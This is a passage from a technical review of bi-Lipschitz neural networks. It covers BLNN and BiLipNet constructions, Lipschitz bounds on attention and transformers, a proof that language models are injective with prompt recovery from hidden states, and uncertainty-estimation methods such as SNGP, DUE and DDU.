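The BLNN (bi-Lipschitz neural network) of Kinoshita and Toyoizumi has two settings, a and b, which guarantee L1 ≥ a and L2 ≤ a + b for the whole network. It computes its output from an input x in four steps:

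1. Take a network G(y) that is convex in y, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Non-negative weights between the hidden layers and convex activation functions that never decrease ensure this. Each layer also receives y directly, through weights of any sign.
2. Add a bowl-shaped term to get F(y) = G(y) + ‖y‖²/(2b).
3. Find the y that maximizes y·x − F(y). The maximum value is the Legendre–Fenchel transform of F at x, and the maximizing y is the gradient of that transform.
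4. Output y + a·x.

The proof takes only a few lines. At the maximum, the gradient of F equals x, so ∇G(y) + y/b = x. Take a second input x' with solution y', and write Δx = x − x' and Δy = y − y'. Subtracting the two equations and taking the inner product with Δy gives

(∇G(y) − ∇G(y'))·Δy + ‖Δy‖²/b = Δx·Δy

The first term is never negative, because the slope of a convex function never decreases as we move along a line. So ‖Δy‖²/b ≤ Δx·Δy ≤ ‖Δx‖·‖Δy‖, which gives ‖Δy‖ ≤ b·‖Δx‖. Adding a·x makes the upper constant at most a + b.

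The equation also implies that Δx·Δy ≥ 0. The inner product of the output difference Δy + a·Δx with Δx is therefore at least a·‖Δx‖², so the output difference has norm at least a·‖Δx‖. Neither bound weakens with depth, because the derivation doesn't go layer by layer.

Suppose the input x is a single number, a = 1, b = 4 and G(y) = c·y²/2. Then the solution is y = x/(c + 1/4). The output, x + y, is 5x for c = 0 and 3x for c = 1/4, and it approaches x as c grows. Training can therefore reach any slope above 1 and up to 5 by changing G.

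### Tests of the prescribed constants

On the line y = 50x, the BLNN reached zero loss once the limit L was raised to 50, whereas networks with spectral normalization needed a limit of about 100. This test suits the BLNN because, with a constant G, the network computes exactly the line with the steepest allowed slope. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also found that randomly initialized BLNNs usually had an L2 close to the limit.

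They therefore also tried a limit far too high, L = 1,000. The BLNN learned the line y = x without difficulty, while the layer-wise designs they compared it with learned more slowly or produced curves that fluctuated around the line.

In another test, the target was x for negative inputs and x + 1 for the rest. To approximate the jump at 0, a network has to be as steep there as its limit allows. The table gives the steepest measured slope as a share of the limit L, averaged over five runs of networks with 4,000 to 5,000 weights.

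| Network | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 80% | 69% | 33% |
| Orthogonal layers | 75% | 49% | 15% |
| BiLipNet | 98% | 59% | 7% |
| BLNN | 100% | 99% | 100% |

A low share can mean that the guaranteed bound is loose or that training failed to find the steepest function available. Both are equally bad for a user who wants to fit a steep function, but only the first is a problem with the bound. The test also gives no information about L1.

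The lower constant can hurt training if it is too large for the next layer. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi combined the BLNN with DUQ's classifier on the half-moons data. The combined model reached 99% accuracy with a = b = 2 but only 50%, which is chance, with a = b = 5. Both settings allow the same distortion, so the failure comes from the absolute size of the features. This explanation is plausible because DUQ's kernel has a fixed length scale.

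### What the BLNN costs and cannot compute

Step 3 requires solving an optimization problem for every input, including after training. The problem has a single solution, which Kinoshita and Toyoizumi find by gradient descent. In their tests of the constants, they stopped when the gradient was shorter than 0.001 or after 1,000 steps. When the gradient is that short, y is within 0.001·b of the exact solution, so the distance between two outputs can be wrong by up to 0.002·b. This error matters only for inputs that are very close together. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi prove an upper bound that holds after any number of steps, but they rely on experiments for the lower bound after a finite number of steps.

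For training, they derive a formula for the gradient that uses only the solution y, not the steps that led to it. In a benchmark with 1.4 million weights and inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, the formula reduced computation about tenfold and memory about a hundredfold. One iteration still took roughly ten times the resources of an ordinary network.

A single BLNN can compute only gradients of convex functions. This excludes −x and every rotation of the plane except the identity, even though rotations preserve all distances. Stacking BLNNs allows more functions, but the bi-Lipschitz constants of the BLNNs multiply, as in any layered design.

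A BLNN's output also has as many numbers as its input. To change the dimension, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi insert a fixed matrix between two BLNNs. The matrix either appends zeros, which preserves both bounds, or drops coordinates, which preserves only the upper one. They defend dropping coordinates by saying that the combination can represent any bi-Lipschitz map to fewer dimensions. This defence fails because, by the dimension theorem, no such map exists on the whole space.

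Their experiments on images rarely use the lower bound in full. For the full-size clothing images of FashionMNIST, they used a network with 449,000 weights that kept 50 of 784 coordinates, and they chose a = 0, which prescribes no positive L1. A smaller experiment used a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. It shrank the images with max pooling, then expanded the resulting 196 numbers to 256 features. The expansion preserves the lower bound, but the bound applies only to the shrunken images. For CIFAR-10, they placed a convolutional BLNN in front of an ordinary DUQ network, which can still map inputs that the BLNN separated to the same output.

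If only a few inputs need the bounds, a partial version restricts the convexity and the optimization to those variables. This takes much less computation, but it leaves the network's dependence on the other variables unconstrained, so the bounds don't cover them.

### BiLipNet

BiLipNet avoids solving an optimization problem for every input and goes back to fixing constants layer by layer. In *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024), Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester build it from "feed-through" layers and orthogonal layers. A feed-through layer f is strongly monotone, which means that for some μ > 0 and all pairs of inputs

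(f(x) − f(x'))·(x − x') ≥ μ·‖x − x'‖²

The left side is at most ‖f(x) − f(x')‖·‖x − x'‖, so the layer's L1 is at least μ. Each layer also has a certified upper constant. The weights are computed from free parameters in a way that makes both bounds hold for any parameter values, so training needs no rescaling step.

A strongly monotone layer cannot turn a difference between inputs by 90 degrees or more. With orthogonal layers between them, the network as a whole is free of this restriction. A square orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so it has L1 = L2 = 1 and leaves the guaranteed constants unchanged. If the whole network is allowed a distortion of 10 and has two feed-through layers, each can have a distortion of √10 ≈ 3.2.

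Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester report much tighter bounds for BiLipNet than for residual networks with spectral normalization. In Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's jump test, however, BiLipNet reached a smaller share of its Lipschitz limit than the network with spectral normalization did at L = 10 and L = 50. The two findings need not conflict, because the jump test used a small BiLipNet with a scalar input and no orthogonal layers. BiLipNet also had to satisfy a lower bound, unlike the network with spectral normalization. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also found no competitive settings for BiLipNet combined with DUQ.

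Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester propose using the network mainly for optimization. They apply a quadratic function to its output, which in the simplest case gives f(x) = ½‖h(x)‖². Since h has a positive L1 and maps the space onto itself, exactly one input has h(x) = 0, and this is the minimum of f. The gradient of f is J(x)ᵀh(x), whose length is at least L1·‖h(x)‖, so it is zero only at the minimum and gradient descent cannot get stuck in another local minimum. They demonstrate this on versions of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem for optimizers.

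### Layers that control only the upper side

Most work on prescribed constants aims at robustness to small changes and provides only L2. For example, an orthogonal layer preserves all distances, but a ReLU after it can still merge inputs. One way to obtain an orthogonal matrix is to compute the matrix exponential of V − Vᵀ for any square matrix V. In two dimensions this gives a rotation whose angle training can adjust freely. Other designs use a matrix that is only approximately orthogonal, which takes less computation.

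Newer layers treat the weights and the activation function together. One of them, as Kinoshita and Toyoizumi describe it, computes

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b)

and has L2 ≤ 1 for every W and b. It looks like a residual block, but its branch can have a Lipschitz constant of 2. With one input number, W = 1 and b = 0, it computes −|x|, which sends 1 and −1 to the same output. The upper bound holds exactly as promised, and L1 is 0.

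SLL layers generalize this design. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to residual blocks with several inner layers. They write the upper-bound condition as one large matrix inequality, as LipSDP does. They then factor the matrix so that the inequality holds whenever certain smaller matrices are positive, and construct the weights to ensure this. They report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL layers on 121 tabular data sets. Their method does not prescribe a lower constant.

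### Comparison of the methods

In the table, a hard constraint holds for all weights that training can reach, while a soft one only adds to the loss.

| Method | Side controlled | Hard or soft | Whole network or per layer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ's gradient penalty | neither; one gradient length | soft | whole | gradient of a gradient at each step |
| BLAE's Jacobian penalty | both, locally | soft | whole decoder | singular values at sampled inputs |
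| BLAE's pairwise penalty | both, for sampled pairs | soft | whole encoder | distances between all pairs of examples |
| Reconstruction loss | lower, if the decoder's L2 is limited | soft | whole | training a decoder |
| Residual blocks with α < 1 | both | hard | per layer | power iteration; fixed-point steps to invert |
| Coupling blocks with variable scale | neither globally | invertibility only | per layer | little; the inverse may be unstable |
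| BLNN | both | hard, up to solver error | whole | an optimization for every input |
| BiLipNet | both | hard | per layer | equal dimensions; constants multiply |
| Orthogonal layers with ReLU | upper | hard | per layer | constructing orthogonal matrices |
| SLL layers | upper | hard | per layer | computing scaling factors from the weights |
| LDLT networks | upper | hard | per residual block | matrix factorizations |

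## Transformers and language models

A language model receives a prompt, which is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary). Unlike pixel values, tokens cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so an injective model has a positive L1 under any distance between prompts. The important question is how small L1 is.

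Counting gives a limit. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, accepts up to 1,024 of them and represents each position by 768 numbers. That allows N ≈ 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full-length prompts. Suppose their features all lie in a ball of radius R and are at least δ apart. Balls of radius δ/2 around them then don't overlap, and comparing volumes gives

δ ≤ 2R / (N^(1/768) − 1)

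which is about a millionth of R. If we measure input distance by the number of differing tokens, distinct prompts are at least 1 apart, so L1 is at most this δ. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, however, and ordinary text could be much better separated.

Counting the tokens that differ between two prompts treats every replacement alike. The main alternative is the straight-line distance between the prompts' lists of embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to its tokens. Neither method measures meaning directly, and the embedding distance requires prompts of equal length, though *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) derives bounds that also compare sequences of different lengths.

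A transformer passes the embeddings through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines information from different positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The attention layer and the feed-forward network are both branches with a skip connection. After the last block, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, called the last-token state.

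### Why attention has no global upper constant

For position i, attention gives every position j a score, the dot product xᵢᵀAxⱼ, where A is a learned matrix. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the vectors xⱼ, multiplied by a second learned matrix V.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this map has no finite L2 on unbounded inputs. Their argument works even when each vector is a single number. Let A = V = 1, and let three positions hold 0, t and −t. The first position's scores are all 0, so its weights are equal and its output is 0. If we raise its value to a small ε, the weights shift towards t, and the output becomes approximately

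(2t²/3 + 1/3) · ε

The slope is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit.

The factor t² arises because t enters twice, once in the scores and once in the average. The softmax itself is not the cause. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 and reports ratios of up to 0.4999 on GPT-2's attention scores.

Kim and colleagues propose computing attention scores from the negative squared distance between two vectors instead of their dot product. In the example, the distant values t and −t then receive almost no weight. The layer has a finite L2 if the same learned matrix transforms both vectors before the comparison. The bound on L2 grows with the sequence length n, roughly as √n·log n. Dividing the layer by a bound on L2 gives an attention branch that meets the condition for an invertible residual block.

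### How the upper constant grows with length

Ordinary attention has a finite L2 when its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a finite set of prompts guarantees this, and normalization layers also limit the length of each vector. For n vectors no longer than R, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that

L2 ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

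where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are spectral norms. With both norms and R equal to 1, the bound is 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000.

The growth with √n occurs because many positions can copy the same token. If 100 positions do so, changing that token's vector by 1 changes each of the 100 outputs by 1, so the combined output moves a straight-line distance of √100 = 10. Castin and colleagues also constructed inputs on which the local constant of trained models grew at this rate.

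Castin and colleagues ran extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles through BERT and GPT-2, and used power iteration to find the largest singular value of the Jacobian of single attention layers. This value usually grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so a text 16 times as long doubled it, while √n growth would have quadrupled it. In pretrained GPT-2, however, it sometimes grew faster than √n. They attribute this to longer inputs having larger vectors after normalization, so it doesn't contradict a √n bound that assumes a fixed limit R on the size of the vectors.

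The weights in the bound vary widely between models. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) gives the spectral norm of the product of the two matrices that form A, before division by a constant. The average over layers is 4.9 in Mistral-7B, 83 in GPT-2 XL and 584 in Llama-2-70B. These figures alone do not determine how the models rank by L2, because R and V also differ.

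### What an enforced upper constant costs

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers whose L2 has a guaranteed limit throughout training. They removed layer normalization, divided attention scores by the vector dimension d instead of √d, and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each step. One of their methods shrinks mainly the large singular values instead of rescaling the whole matrix. They also replaced x + g(x) with

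((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · g(x)

where N is the number of layers. If g has a constant of at most 1, so does this combination.

Distance here is the largest change in any token's vector, measured by the root mean square of the change's entries. The models below have 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of next tokens in internet text that they predict correctly.

| Largest allowed weight norm | Guaranteed L2 | Training tokens | Accuracy |
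|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| No limit, standard design | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

Enforcing a useful bound reduced accuracy by almost half, and the model that matched the standard model needed four times as much training text. On Shakespeare's writing, a much smaller transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a lower loss than a public baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues note that this baseline may not be well tuned.

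The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is a poor guide to how the model treats real prompts. Across a batch of 393,000 tokens, no entry of its hidden vectors exceeded 160 in magnitude, so no two of those vectors differed by more than 320 under this distance. If the embeddings of different tokens are at least 0.01 apart, the ratio of hidden-vector distance to embedding distance is at most 32,000 for any two of those prompts. The larger bound also covers arbitrarily small changes to the embeddings, which users cannot make by typing.

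Their residual design can also provide a lower bound. If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the triangle inequality gives each connection a lower constant of at least 1 − 2/N. For 24 such connections with N = 24, these lower bounds multiply to about 0.12. The resulting bound applies to the hidden states at all positions together, not to the last-token state alone.

### What layer normalization discards

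Most transformers normalize each vector before it enters a branch. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The first two steps turn (1, 2, 3), (11, 12, 13) and (10, 20, 30) all into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). They therefore discard two directions at every point: adding the same number to all entries, and stretching the entries away from their mean. RMSNorm, a common variant, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so it discards only the overall length.

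In practice the layer divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant such as 0.00001. This keeps L2 finite, at about 316 for that ε and a learned scale of 1. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) notes that L2 doesn't depend on the number of tokens. With ε, the layer maps (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), which are about 34 apart, to outputs about 0.00001 apart instead of to the same output. It still maps (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) to the same output.

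Skip connections preserve information that normalization removes from a branch's input. In the usual design, a block computes x + g(norm(x)), so the residual stream, the running sum carried by the skip connections, retains each vector's mean and length. If two streams differ only in directions that normalization discards, every branch adds the same vector to both, and their difference reaches the end of the stack unchanged. The final normalization then removes it before the model predicts the next token. The original transformer normalized the sum x + g(x), so its stream lost these directions at every block.

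In all other directions, a branch can cancel differences, because ordinary training does not keep its Lipschitz constant below 1. Cancellation gets harder as the residual stream grows, because normalization divides small differences by the vector's standard deviation. If that deviation is 50, a branch with a constant of 20 after normalization has a local constant of about 0.4, and the block keeps small differences to at least 0.6 of their original size. This bound holds only locally, so distant points may still collide.

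### The injectivity theorem

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer used for text generation almost surely gives every prompt a different last-token state. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, exact arithmetic and analytic activation functions, which equal their power series near every point. GELU and tanh are analytic, but ReLU is not. The starting weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

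The proof has three steps:

1. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their last-token states is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero.
2. Some choice of weights separates the prompts. If their last tokens differ, the model can simply pass on the embedding and position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the end. The distance is therefore not zero everywhere, and random weights give a collision with probability zero. This remains true for all pairs together, because there are finitely many.
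3. A gradient step is also an analytic map, and it can flatten a region of positive volume only at exceptional weights. Training therefore cannot move the random weights into the collision set with positive probability.

The theorem requires discrete prompts. Twenty tokens in GPT-2 Small have 15,360 embedding numbers, while the last-token state has 768, so by the dimension theorem some sequences of arbitrary embedding vectors must map to the same state. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise describes language models as invertible on language but not on arbitrary inputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to the model's output probabilities.

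A guarantee that two states differ with probability one does not give a minimum distance between them. For example, if the distance were |θ|, with θ drawn from a standard Gaussian, it would be positive with probability one but below 0.01 in 0.8% of draws. A language model has a vast number of prompt pairs, so the distance between states can be extremely small for some of them.

### Searches for collisions

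Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web pages, mixed text and Python code, and compared all 5 billion pairs in six models. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 after the last.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) estimates minimum distances and lower bi-Lipschitz constants in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models. Both tend to grow with depth because the hidden vectors get longer, but they stay roughly stable when rescaled by a typical vector length for each layer, so the growth need not mean better separation. These estimates are upper bounds on the true values because they use only a sample of pairs. The paper also reports no exact collisions in its prompt sets, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

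In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's, appended every vocabulary token to each, and again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model. This fits Gemma 3's vocabulary of roughly 262,000 tokens if we compare only continuations of the same prompt, but the same calculation gives about 13 billion for GPT-2's smaller vocabulary.

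They also compressed the weights to 8 or 4 bits and state that this more than doubled the smallest distance. Their table supports this for 8 bits in all three models, but for 4 bits only in Phi-4-mini. The larger distances could again reflect longer vectors. Compressing weights also differs from storing the hidden states in few bits, which would force different states to coincide.

### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

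Nikolaou and colleagues use injectivity to build an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SipIt can recover the tokens in order. It tries candidates for the first token until the computed state matches the observed one, fixes that token and moves to the next position. The number of trials is at most the prompt length times the vocabulary size.

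On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking 28 seconds each on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when trying tokens in random order. SipIt was faster because it used gradients to choose promising tokens. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, SipIt still recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts, trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each step.

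The method tolerates errors in the observed states smaller than Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest distance between the states of two possible next tokens. Δ is at least the minimum distance over all prompts, and probably much larger, because each candidate token directly enters the residual stream at its own position. It is harder to use the last state alone to distinguish two prompts that differ only 500 tokens before the end. Injectivity makes this possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

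### Near-collisions in long prompts

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that the last-token states of some different prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. The proof compares a sequence with the same sequence after repeating its last token, and it assumes bounded vectors and position information that fades with distance. As the sequence grows, each token's share of the attention shrinks, so one extra copy barely changes the weighted average. Both prompts must end in the same token, because otherwise the residual stream would carry the difference between the two tokens to the last layer.

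A simple model has both properties, injectivity and near-collisions. Take a 0 followed by n ones, and let attention average them equally. The result is n/(n + 1), which is different for every n. But adding another 1 changes it by only

1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

For n = 50 this is 0.00038, and for n = 1,000 it is about 0.000001. A positive L1 exists for any fixed maximum length, but no single positive L1 works for all lengths. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that the distance is not zero for a fixed maximum length is therefore compatible with Barbero and colleagues' proof that it approaches zero as the length grows.

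Barbero and colleagues also measured the effect in Gemma 7B. When a prompt contained a row of about 50 ones, adding another 1 changed the last-layer representation by little more than machine precision. With random digits, the difference shrank more slowly as the sequence grew, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart.

Repetition probably explains the early collapse better than the general theorem does. Identical tokens receive nearly identical scores, so attention spreads its weight among them, whereas with varied text it can concentrate on one token. If scores range from −10 to 10, a single token can keep most of the weight until the prompt approaches about 500 million (e²⁰) tokens.

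The tests of Gemini 1.5 are weaker evidence for lost information. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in zero, the model began to answer "one" when the row reached around 300 digits. But a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably, so the model could still identify the zero with the hint.

### Finite numerical precision

Computers round the numbers that both theorems treat as exact. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the averages for 50 and 51 ones are both 0.98047, so the distance between them is zero, although the exact averages differ.

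For GPT-2 Small, 16-bit storage makes some collisions unavoidable. A state of 768 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 10³⁶⁹⁹ possible values, far fewer than the 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full-length prompts. With 32 bits per number, there are enough values for every prompt to have its own state, but that doesn't ensure that the model maps different prompts to different states.

Rounding errors also accumulate across layers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran TinyLlama-1.1B in two 16-bit formats on the same prompts. The hidden states differed by 0.002 on average after the first layer and 0.93 after the last, though the relative error stayed below 1.3%. A collision threshold of 10⁻⁶ is far smaller than these differences. Two states can remain distinct even when the error is larger than the distance between them, since the same computer may round them consistently to different values. But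 someone who recomputes the states in another format may be unable to tell which prompt produced them.

Even with exact arithmetic, a linear readout needs large weights to separate representations that are close together. It needs a weight of about 2,650 to give the averages for 50 and 51 ones scores that differ by 1, and about a million for 1,000 and 1,001 ones. These weights magnify rounding errors by the same factor. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails to find information about the prompt, the hidden state still contains it. That is correct in exact arithmetic, but the differences that encode the information may be too small for the probe, or the model's own next layer, to use.

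## Effects on out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty

SNGP, DUE and DDU estimate uncertainty by comparing an input's features with those of the training examples. They use a bi-Lipschitz condition to keep unfamiliar inputs from having the same features as familiar ones.

For spectral normalization to improve uncertainty estimates through the bi-Lipschitz condition, it has to change the constants L1 and L2, the change has to reduce feature collapse, and less collapse has to improve the estimates. Most experiments measure only the uncertainty estimates, which can improve for other reasons. The main comparisons date from 2020 to 2022 and use networks that are small by current standards.

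### Why the output layer needs feature distances

An ordinary classifier ends in a linear layer, so its confidence depends on the distance from the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier has two classes and a single feature h, which lies between −1 and 1 for all training examples. It gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2h)). This probability is 0.88 at h = 1 and almost exactly 1 at h = 10, where there are no training examples.

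In a Gaussian process, uncertainty depends on the distance from the training examples. With one training example, no noise and SNGP's kernel, the variance of the prediction at feature distance r is

1 − exp(−r²)

which is 0 at the example, 0.63 at r = 1 and 0.98 at r = 2. If the input is D away from the example, the lower bound gives r ≥ L1·D, so the variance is at least 1 − exp(−L1²D²). With L1 = 0.5 and D = 4, that is 0.98. The upper bound keeps slightly altered training examples from looking unfamiliar. With L2 = 4, an input 0.05 away from the example has a variance of at most 0.04.

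The guarantee becomes very weak when L1 is very small. Ten residual blocks with α = 0.5 guarantee an L1 of only 0.001. At that value, the guaranteed variance is just 0.003, even for the two most distant CIFAR-10 images possible. If SNGP works on photographs, this guarantee does not explain why. Trained networks may preserve distances much better than the theorem requires.

### The minimax argument for distance awareness

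Liu and colleagues use a worst-case argument to show that a model needs to measure how far an input is from its training data. The training data determine the correct predictions only for familiar inputs. For other inputs, any label could be correct, so Liu and colleagues look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss.

They use the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. For a prediction p and true class k, it equals

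‖p‖² + 1 − 2p_k

With ten classes, a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others scores 0.009 if it is right and 1.81 if it is wrong. A uniform prediction of 0.1 per class scores 0.9 whichever class is correct.

Only the uniform prediction has a worst case as low as 0.9. Averaged over the K possible true classes, the score of a prediction p is ‖p‖² + 1 − 2/K, and the worst case is at least as large as this average. The average is smallest only when all probabilities are equal. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for a wider family of losses that includes the logarithmic loss.

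The best overall prediction is therefore a mixture. If P is the probability that the input belongs to the training domain, the model should predict

P · (learned prediction) + (1 − P) · (1/K)

For example, if the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and P is 0.5, the mixture gives it 0.5.

The argument is deliberately pessimistic. Liu and colleagues note that a pickup truck may be absent from the training classes but still resemble the class "truck", so a uniform prediction would discard useful information.

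The paper calls a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with an input's average distance from the training data, and presents this as necessary for good uncertainty estimates. But the minimax result requires only P, and the proof doesn't make P a function of distance.

The average distance is also a poor choice. Suppose half the training inputs are at −10 and half at 10. An input at 0 is 10 away from all of them. An input at 10 coincides with half of them and is 20 away from the rest, so its average distance is also 10. The definition assigns both inputs the same uncertainty, although only the input at 0 is unfamiliar. A Gaussian process gives the input at 0 a much higher variance, which is sensible but violates the definition. The distance to the nearest training example would be a better measure.

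### How SNGP, DUE and DDU compute their scores

An exact Gaussian process has to invert a table of similarities between all N training examples, which takes work proportional to N³. SNGP avoids this with 1,024 random features of the form

φ_i(h) = √(2/1024) · cos(w_i · h + b_i)

The entries of w_i come from a standard Gaussian, b_i is uniform between 0 and 2π, and both stay fixed during training. The inner product of φ(h) and φ(h') is approximately the average of cos(w · (h − h')) over random w. This average equals exp(−‖h − h'‖²/2), the kernel of the Gaussian process. A linear layer on these features therefore approximates the Gaussian process.

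In the last pass through the training data, SNGP records how often each combination of random features occurs. For a new input, it uses this record to compute a variance, which is low if the training data contained many similar inputs. It then divides the class scores by

√(1 + (π/8) · variance)

With two classes, a score of 3 means a probability of 0.95 at variance 0 and 0.79 at variance 10.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues object that a model with a fixed number of random features becomes certain everywhere once it has enough data. They trained SNGP on one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle. Its uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 examples, but with a million it was as low as in the regions that contained data.

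DUE instead summarizes the training set with a few artificial examples in feature space, called inducing points, whose positions it adjusts during training. Its uncertainty in the gap was similar for both sizes of training set. On CIFAR-10, DUE needs only ten inducing points and runs about 3% slower than an ordinary classifier. In a one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues found a different fault in this kind of approximation. Its predictions far from the data depended on where the inducing points lay, whereas those of an exact Gaussian process returned to zero. Neither this test nor the one with the gap provides much evidence about image classifiers.

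DDU keeps the ordinary classifier and its training loss. After training, Mukhoti and colleagues fit one Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, using the class's average and covariance matrix. DDU treats an input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under the resulting mixture.

Some methods use the entropy of a classifier's class probabilities to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input itself. A digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is ambiguous however many digits the model has seen. Its entropy is high, because entropy is highest when the class probabilities are all equal. Entropy is a less reliable measure of epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could reduce. A photograph of a shoe is unfamiliar to a digit classifier, but the entropy of the classifier's prediction can be high or low depending on the random initialization.

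DDU relies less on the bi-Lipschitz condition than SNGP does. If we multiply all features by an invertible matrix and refit the Gaussians, every density changes by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs stays the same even if the matrix stretches one direction a thousand times as much as another. In SNGP, the kernel has a fixed scale, so such a change can make distinct inputs look identical. DDU still cannot detect an unfamiliar input whose features coincide with those of familiar ones.

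### Separating normalization from the output layer

Liu and colleagues tested each component of SNGP alone. The table gives AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar inputs, averaged over ten random starts. In the first two columns, a Wide ResNet trained on small photographs must detect photographs of house numbers. In the third, the language model BERT, trained to sort requests to a chatbot among 150 services, must detect requests that belong to none of them. In the fourth, a convolutional network trained to sort DNA sequences into ten classes of bacteria must detect sequences from 60 other classes.

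| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | BERT | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.946 | 0.799 | 0.897 | 0.640 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.945 | 0.798 | 0.922 | 0.658 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.964 | 0.835 | 0.941 | 0.654 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.846 | 0.969 | 0.672 |

On photographs, nearly all of the improvement came from the Gaussian process. Normalization alone had no effect. Adding it to the Gaussian process lowered the AUROC slightly on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.011 on CIFAR-100, where results varied by about 0.02 between runs. In a harder test, where the unfamiliar images came from the other CIFAR dataset, adding it changed the AUROC by at most 0.001.

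Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, shows the same pattern. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error was 0.153 for the standard network, 0.150 with normalization only, 0.100 with the Gaussian process only and 0.099 with both. On ImageNet, normalization alone raised the error from 0.032 to 0.079, but adding it to the Gaussian process lowered the error from 0.017 to 0.013.

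The evidence for normalization is strongest on BERT, where it raised the AUROC by 0.025 without the Gaussian process and by 0.028 with it. Results varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between runs. The calibration error was 0.024 for the standard model, 0.037 with normalization only, 0.075 with the Gaussian process only and 0.014 with both. Each component alone increased the error and the two together reduced it, as we would expect if each depends on the other.

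The theorem about residual blocks cannot explain this result, because attention and BERT's normalization layers violate its assumptions no matter which weight matrices we normalize. Normalizing the weights may still have reduced collapse on ordinary sentences, or it may have helped in the same way as other restrictions on the weights.

Liu and colleagues also tried enforcing the condition with DUQ's gradient penalty, but detection got worse. Adding the penalty to the Gaussian process lowered the AUROC from 0.964 to 0.939 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.835 to 0.777 on CIFAR-100. They attribute the drop to unstable training and to a penalty that restricts the network too much on harder tasks. Because the penalty constrains only one direction in feature space, this result is weak evidence against the bi-Lipschitz condition itself.

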